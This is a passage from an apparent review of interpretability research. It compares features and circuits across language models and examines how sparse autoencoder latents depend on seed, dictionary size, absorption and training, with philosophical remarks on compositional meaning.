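Wang and colleagues also looked for a circuit shared by transformers and Mamba. When a token appears again in a passage, language models often predict the token that followed it earlier. In transformers, one attention head gives each token information about the token before it, and a second head uses this to find what followed the earlier occurrence. To trace the equivalent in Mamba, they replaced activations along chosen paths and measured the effect on the prediction. In layer 17, Mamba combines neighbouring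 tokens and stores the result in its running state, from which it later retrieves the token to predict.

The two models therefore use the same basic procedure with different components. The timing also differs slightly, because Mamba stores the pair one token later than it needs to, and the researchers don't know why. They compared the circuits by inspection and have no numerical measure of the similarity.

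### One dictionary for several models

Researchers can also train a single dictionary for several models instead of matching latents afterwards. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) did this in *SharedSAE* for four models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given latent, such as number 500, is supposed to mean the same thing in all four. The models divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers first lined up stretches of text that all four had finished processing.

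The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries did. When the 128 most active latents were selected separately for each model, all four models had an average of 59 in common per piece of text. Latents in the shared dictionary had correlations between models 1.8 times those of latents trained separately and matched afterwards. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports similar agreement using another method. Its overlap scores of about 0.6 mean that two models share roughly 24 of their 32 active latents.

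Part of this agreement comes from the training. Ognev and colleagues trained each model's latents to reconstruct the other models' activations, which makes the models more likely to share latents. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) explains that joint dictionaries favour shared features in general, because a shared latent reduces the error for both models. But if the models' features had little in common, a shared dictionary should have fitted each of them much worse.

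A better test is to add a model that had no part in creating the dictionary and so could not influence which features it contains. Ognev and colleagues froze the latents' assignments and trained only a new encoder and decoder for Hunyuan-1.8B, a model from another laboratory. They reconstructed Hunyuan's activations as well as a dedicated autoencoder did.

Ognev and colleagues found only partial agreement in how models use the latents they share. They scored each latent's role in responding to input and in shaping output. Across pairs of models, the scores had an average correlation of 0.52 for the input role and 0.48 for the output role. Steering some of the latents moved all the models towards the same concept, but latents that detect particular tokens never worked for steering.

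### Number patterns that come from the text

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that a pattern can recur in almost every model without serving the same function. The researchers examined the numbers 0 to 999, each of which is a single token in Llama 3. A model's embedding assigns every token a vector before the first layer. The researchers arranged the numbers' vectors in numerical order and looked for repeating patterns, using the same mathematics that splits the curve manifold into harmonics.

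Every model tested had strong patterns in its representations of numbers, repeating every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The models ranged from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3 and included Mamba and older methods that only learn word vectors. The same patterns appeared in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

To test whether a model could use the pattern, the researchers trained a linear classifier to predict a number's remainder after division by 2 or by 10 (the latter is its last digit) from the number's embedding. They compared models of about 300 million parameters, all trained on the same 10 billion tokens. In the table, a score of 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

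| Representation of the number | Remainder by 2 | Remainder by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent network | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent network | About 0 | About 0 |
| Frequency in the training text | About 0 | About 0 |

The LSTM's pattern was stronger than the transformer's, but the classifier couldn't use it. This can happen if, for example, a model represents each number below 100 by the sum of its digits. The average value rises by 1 with each step in the last digit, from 4.5 for numbers ending in 0 to 13.5 for those ending in 9, so the pattern repeats every ten numbers. But a later layer has to work with individual numbers, not averages, and it couldn't recover the last digit from a value of 7, because 7, 16 and 25 all have that value.

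The researchers then replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to the original frequencies. The repeating patterns remained, but the classifier's score fell to chance. When they swapped the numbers in one passage with those in another, the score for the last digit fell from 85 to 29. Models therefore learn the usable structure partly from how numbers relate to the words around them. This structure also seems to help with arithmetic, because a model trained on the original text learned addition faster than one trained on the text with randomized numbers.

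Models trained only on addition can learn the same structure in a different way. Two different training algorithms both produced it with sums of up to nine digits. With sums below 1,000, where every number is a single token, whether it appeared depended on the algorithm and the random start. For the longer sums, the model has to add three-digit blocks and keep the remainder after division by 1,000, which it never has to do for sums below 1,000.

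### Shared data and shared architecture

The number patterns show why other comparisons need caution. Pythia and Mamba both learned from the Pile and tokenize text the same way, so their matching latents could be due in large part to the data. The comparison is more informative about architecture, since similar latents formed with and without attention. Even so, architectures that look different can share an important component. Pythia and Mamba both have residual connections, which create a residual stream, and the LSTM learned usable number structure once Fu and colleagues added these connections to it.

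A feature can be real even if networks share it because of their data. Photographs contain dogs and curves, so a network that detects them has learned something about its data. But correlated activity can't show whether several networks compute and use the same feature or the data has only left the same regularity in all of them. Researchers can distinguish these cases by comparing circuits and by running experiments that change the feature.

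Unlike InceptionV1, the mice in the mouse study had not learned to see from ImageNet, and their brains don't learn by adjusting the weights of a convolutional network to match labels. The resemblance in that study is looser than the one among artificial networks, but it is harder to attribute to a common training set.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a broader form of convergence, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes this as the claim that as networks grow, their representations of different kinds of data, such as images and text, become more alike and approach a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's theory that the things we perceive are shadows of ideal forms.

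This hypothesis concerns the arrangement of inputs more than individual features. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that the original test measured whether different models place similar inputs close together. Rotating all of a network's activation vectors would keep that arrangement the same but change what every neuron responds to. Two networks could therefore agree completely on this test without having a single matching neuron.

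The original study used 1,024 images with captions. For each image-caption pair, one can find the ten most similar images according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then count how many pairs appear in both lists. Two lists chosen at random would overlap by about 1% on average.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that this agreement falls sharply in larger collections unless the number of neighbours compared grows in proportion. Ten neighbours among a thousand images would become 10,000 among a million. With that many neighbours, two models may agree that a picture belongs with other pictures of dogs but disagree about which dogs it most resembles. They conclude that the models share coarse structure, but that there is no evidence the models converge on one representation. They also found that agreement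 with vision models stops rising for recent, stronger language models.

Whether networks appear to converge also depends on how similarity is measured. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarizes work by Gröger and colleagues, who found that larger models can score higher simply because of their size. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from randomly shuffled data, most of the apparent convergence with scale disappeared on measures of overall similarity. Larger models still matched more often on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. This may be compatible with the result from larger collections, since an image's nearest neighbours in a small collection can still be quite unlike it.

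## How far the features found depend on the method used to find them

Wang and colleagues, who matched latents between Pythia and Mamba, also trained two sets of autoencoders on the same copy of Pythia. The correlation between a latent in one set and its best match in the other averaged only 0.81, so the latents an autoencoder learns do not depend on the network alone.

Researchers have found three signs that latents are not simply the network's own units. A second autoencoder finds some different latents, a larger dictionary changes some existing entries as well as adding new ones, and a network with random weights still yields some latents worth naming.

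### The same network with a different random start

An autoencoder starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained top-k autoencoders with different seeds on the same data in the same order. They then paired the latents of two autoencoders one-to-one, choosing the pairs that maximized average similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. A latent counted as shared only if it was paired with the same latent both times and their cosine similarity was above 0.7 each time.

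Two dictionaries of about 33,000 latents for an MLP layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, while two dictionaries of 131,000 latents for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even across nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the latents appeared in just one.

Unmatched latents are harder to interpret on average, but some have a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given only this description, a language model could identify with 86.5% accuracy which passages activated the latent. The latent paired with it in the other dictionary was almost perpendicular to it and responded to word fragments. A single training run can therefore miss features that another run would find.

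Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more overlap: across 96 top-k autoencoders trained on GPT-2, a latent had a counterpart in about 75% of the other runs on average. But they compared only decoder directions, which is a looser test. They also used a smaller dictionary of 16,384 latents, and Paulo and Belrose had found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow.

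About half the latents, called stable, recurred in at least 95% of the runs, and about a tenth, called unstable, recurred in at most 5%. Unstable latents fire less often and tend to respond to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents.

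The size of each group depends on the kind of autoencoder. The table compares three kinds with similar numbers of active latents, including JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent and sets activations below it to zero.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
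| Top-k | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The older design is the most reproducible but explains the least. In top-k autoencoders, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% even after 10 billion tokens of training, so longer training doesn't remove the instability.

Two dictionaries can contain different directions and still describe the same structure. Suppose a network represents a concept as points spread evenly around a circle. One autoencoder places three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another places three at 60, 180 and 300. Both can reconstruct every point on the circle, with the same average penalty. But each latent is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, which gives a cosine of 0.5, so the usual test would find no shared features. Bhalla and colleagues argue that we should expect this kind of instability if concepts lie on manifolds.

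Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features their own directions and put the other 20 in a single plane. Autoencoders found the first 80 almost perfectly with every seed. Latents for the other 20 had counterparts in only about a quarter of the runs, although the runs found similar regions.

In GPT-2, unstable latents from different seeds also occupied much the same region of activation space. This evidence is weaker because the region takes up around 60% of the available dimensions, and two regions of that size would overlap considerably by chance. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown that every unstable latent arises in this way.

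### The same network with a larger dictionary

Bricken and colleagues hoped that a large enough dictionary might contain the network's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say that such a dictionary would have to be unique, complete and atomic (its entries don't break down into smaller ones).

To test whether a small dictionary for GPT-2 was complete, researchers added latents to it one at a time from a larger dictionary. If the reconstruction improved, the new latent carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the new latent duplicated information already there, and the researchers could replace the older equivalent latents with the new one.

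Some latents in a dictionary of 1,536 closely matched latents in a dictionary of 768, and others did not. One of the unmatched latents was for the phrase "make sure". On text that activated it, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger one. In all, 657 of the 1,536 latents had no close match, and on text that activated them, the smaller dictionary's error also rose more on average than the larger one's.

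The largest dictionary is not necessarily the best, because larger dictionaries also merge features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, so that a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can use nine, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only one. The larger dictionary is sparser but contains no new information. Bricken and colleagues had raised the same worry about latents for "the" in text on particular subjects.

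To look for latents that combine simpler features, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 latents. It rebuilt each direction from about four entries in a list of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein was rebuilt from entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of the entries used for a latent picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The 2,304 entries also resembled the latents in a dictionary of about the same size trained directly on GPT-2.

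Given these results, no dictionary size is obviously best. A larger dictionary misses fewer features but contains more entries that combine simpler ones. Leask and colleagues advise choosing the size to suit the task.

The Einstein example makes the case against larger dictionaries look more complete than it is. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts it found may not capture everything in them. One would expect this if the model knows facts about Einstein that aren't true of other famous German scientists. The study also covers only two language models and none of the very large dictionaries.

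### Latents from networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights has learned no concepts, so it is a good control. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomized weights. A language model described each of 100 latents from each autoencoder, then judged from the description alone whether the marked tokens in a passage were ones that activated the latent.

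In the larger models, the scores for trained and randomized networks were similar. Scores fell almost to chance only in a second control, which replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared. This suggests that randomized networks score highly because they still give a word such as "salt" a similar vector each time, so an autoencoder can find a latent for the word and a language model can easily describe that latent.

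A better measure is how many different tokens activate a latent. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero for a latent that fires on only one token and log₂ 8 = 3 bits for one whose activation is divided equally among eight. Average entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained network, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in the randomized networks.

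Comparing latents across random seeds also helps distinguish trained models from untrained ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialized GPT-2, the latents that recurred across seeds largely disappeared, although automated descriptions of the latents could still score well. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a latent's description predicted which tokens the latent would make more likely if the model had been trained, but not if it had random weights. High interpretability scores alone are therefore poor evidence that a latent reflects something the model learned, but stability across seeds and effects on output tokens can provide further evidence.

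Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and randomized parts of the autoencoder. In one version, they gave the dictionary random directions and let each direction turn only slightly during training, so that its cosine with the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. On Gemma 2 2B, this version nearly matched ordinary autoencoders on three standard tests:

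- Language models described its latents almost as accurately (0.87, compared with 0.90).
- A single latent was almost as good at detecting a concept such as the sentiment of a review (0.69, compared with 0.72).
- Swapping latents changed one fact about a city without disturbing others equally well (0.73, compared with 0.72).

Directions that can move only "slightly" during training can still learn a good deal. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with almost any target, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Fixing the directions completely lowered the variance explained from 0.85 to 0.58 and the score for changing facts to about 0.6, but it hardly changed the result of the test with a single latent. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will track almost any common concept by luck.

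Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them found only 7 to 9% of the features, and the top-k version found 43%. Nearly all the features the autoencoders found were common.

The researchers present this as a criticism of how the field measures success, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reaches a similar conclusion about SAEBench, the standard set of tests. It advises against using two of the SAEBench measures and finds the others noisy.

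### Why a latent for "starts with S" misses "short"

A latent can recur in every run, have a clear description and still fail on cases it should cover. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied latents for the first letter of a word, because the right answer is easy to check. In a public dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 fires on most words that begin with S but not on "short", even though the model can identify S as that word's first letter.

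On "short", latent 1085 fires instead of latent 6510. It responds to all forms of that word. Its direction is only slightly aligned with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as much as latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of that direction to the reconstruction.

The researchers measured how much removing each latent lowered the model's preference for the letter S over the other letters. Removing latent 1085 lowered it far more than removing any other. When they took the "starts with S" part out of latent 1085's direction and repeated the test, what remained had no significant effect. The word's latent was carrying the first-letter information in place of a latent for the letter, which the researchers call absorption.

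The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Suppose the network stores "starts with S" and "short" as two perpendicular directions. The word "sun" then has the activation vector (1, 0), and "short" has (1, 1). Two dictionaries can represent both words exactly:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Total strength for "sun" | Total strength for "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
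| Absorbing | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 0 + 1.41 = 1.41 |

The absorbing dictionary has a lower penalty and no greater error, so training favours it. Its first latent still points towards "starts with S", but the latent's encoder subtracts the second coordinate from the first, so its activation is 1 for "sun" and 0 for "short". Unlike the merging of colours and shapes, absorption doesn't need extra latents.

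An experiment with four artificial features confirmed this. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder found all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing where both were present.

Absorption is stronger evidence than seed dependence that a latent can differ from the network's own unit. The model has the information about "short" in the same direction as for other words, and the exception exists only in the dictionary. Comparing autoencoders trained from different seeds may not reveal absorption, because the same penalty favors it in all of them. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity didn't get rid of it. An unnoticed exception could matter a great deal in a latent that is supposed to detect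 deception.

Newer designs aim to prevent absorption. Grindrod describes Matryoshka autoencoders, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025. The first group of latents must reconstruct the activation vector alone, then the first and second groups must do so together, and so on. This reduces absorption because a general latent in the first group can't leave exceptions to a specific latent in a later group when the first group must also reconstruct the vector without it. *Tree SAE* (2026) instead tries to learn the hierarchy among features directly.

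### What the dictionary leaves out

An autoencoder's latents don't capture all of each activation vector, and losing the remainder can greatly reduce a model's performance. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with their autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

More latents help, but perhaps only up to a point. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of many autoencoders trained on GPT-4. One part of the error shrinks as the dictionary grows. The other depends only on k, the number of active latents, and as a share of the variance it is

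e^(−1.32) × k^(−0.085)

This gives about 20% for 32 active latents and 16% for 512, however large the dictionary. These are extrapolations, and nobody has trained an autoencoder large enough to check them. The researchers also found that larger language models need more latents to reach the same error.

They suggest that the variance a dictionary misses could be noise or some other structure. If it were all noise, losing it would do no harm. But at least in smaller dictionaries, part of the missing variance comes from ordinary features, such as GPT-2's "make sure" feature.

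The unexplained variance matters most for claims about what a model lacks. Paulo and Belrose recall an early hope that researchers could list all of a model's features and so check, for example, that it would never lie. With a fifth of the variance unexplained, finding no latent for lying would do little to show that the model never lies. The unexplained variance matters less for claims that a feature exists, since researchers can test that feature by itself.

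### Latents compared with plain probes

Since nobody has a list of a language model's true features, researchers can ask whether latents are useful. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tests them on probing, a task at which they ought to do well. A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activation vectors to detect something, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. If latents correspond to concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should need less data than one that uses the raw activations.

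The researchers collected 113 such tasks and used public dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they trained a probe on the latents, usually 16 or 128, whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They compared this probe with five ordinary methods that used the raw activations.

For each task, they picked the method that did best on a validation set, as someone choosing a tool would, and then measured it on new data. They did this once with latent-based probes among the options and once without, because comparing the best of many such probes with a single baseline would have been unfair. With plenty of data, this procedure chose a latent-based probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result was slightly worse than when those probes were excluded.

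Latents also brought no meaningful gain under harder conditions, when the researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class much rarer than the other, or mislabeled up to half the examples. They often did worse than ordinary probes when the test data differed from the training data, for example by being in another language.

One advantage of latents here is that people can read their descriptions. In a task about the phrase "living room", one of the eight latents a probe used was for objects in scientific experiments. Discarding the less relevant latents improved the probe's performance on the changed data. But when the researchers used latents to find mislabelled data and misleading patterns, simple methods without latents revealed similar problems.

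These tests all start from a concept that is already labelled. The main argument for latents is that they can reveal concepts nobody thought to label, which a probe can't do. For example, Gurnee and colleagues made little progress on line breaking until they used latents to find out what Claude 3.5 Haiku was counting, and nobody had expected a separate latent for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Bhalla and colleagues also cite work that used autoencoders to debug models in public use and to find candidate biomarkers in a model of epigenetic data.

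An incomplete dictionary, or one that varies with the seed, is less of a problem for discovery. A latent that appears in only one run out of nine can still point to something real, which a researcher can then test with a probe or an intervention. But such successes are individual cases, and a fair comparison would also count the latents that looked promising and did not lead to a finding.

### Are meanings built from parts?

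Long before sparse autoencoders existed, philosophers disagreed about whether a word's meaning is made of simpler meanings. On one view it is, as "bachelor" combines "unmarried" and "man". On another, called holism, a word's meaning comes from its relations to many other words. Grindrod considers which view better fits language models.

Latents seem to favour the view that a word's meaning is made of parts. If an autoencoder rebuilds the vector for "king" by adding latents for masculinity, royalty and leadership, these look like the parts of its meaning. Latents also improve on the older version of this view because they have strengths, so a part can be present to some degree. Philosophers found few words besides "bachelor" with a satisfactory definition, perhaps because they assumed that a part must be either present or absent.

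Grindrod replies that the parts from which a vector can be rebuilt need not be parts of a meaning. If someone printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten strips, many strips would be identical, and one could rebuild thousands of words from a common stock. Nobody would think the strips were units of meaning. Unlike the strips, many latents make sense to people, and Grindrod accepts that this counts in favour of the first view.

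The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised another difficulty. If "red" contains "colour" as a part, removing that part should leave something, but it is hard to say what would be red without being a colour. Giving features strengths makes the problem worse, since it isn't clear what a king with half the royalty would be.

Grindrod argues against the first view mainly from the latents themselves, many of which concern grammar or computer code. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has far more latents than the language has words, so it isn't limited to a small set of basic meanings. Absorption can also produce a latent for women's names other than "Lily", which is not a plausible basic meaning.

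The holist alternative starts from the fact that words with similar meanings have similar vectors. Two models can give a word the same nearest neighbours even if they use different coordinates or different numbers of dimensions. On this view, meaning lies in the pattern of neighbours, and latents are further points in that pattern, with the same status as words. This fits the arrangement of the latents around the Golden Gate Bridge, and it fits the seed experiments to the extent that different dictionaries preserve the same regions while dividing them differently.

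The holist will find it harder to dismiss the stable half of the latents and the experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California and got "Sacramento". One component changed while the rest of the sentence kept its effect, as parts should allow. A holist could answer that the California latents mean California only because of how they relate to everything else in the model. The experiment can't settle this, because it shows what a component does but not why it has its meaning.

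One difficulty for holism is that a network of related meanings needs separate points, but there is always another direction between any two directions. Grindrod answers that nothing meaningful lies halfway between a latent for salt and one for air conditioning. The days of the week support this, since Llama represents them as seven clusters with nothing in between. Curve orientation is a counterexample, because there is always another angle between any two. Grindrod allows for some continuous meanings, such as "tall", but a network of separate points could include them only by picking out positions along the scale, as InceptionV1's ten curve neurons do for orientation.
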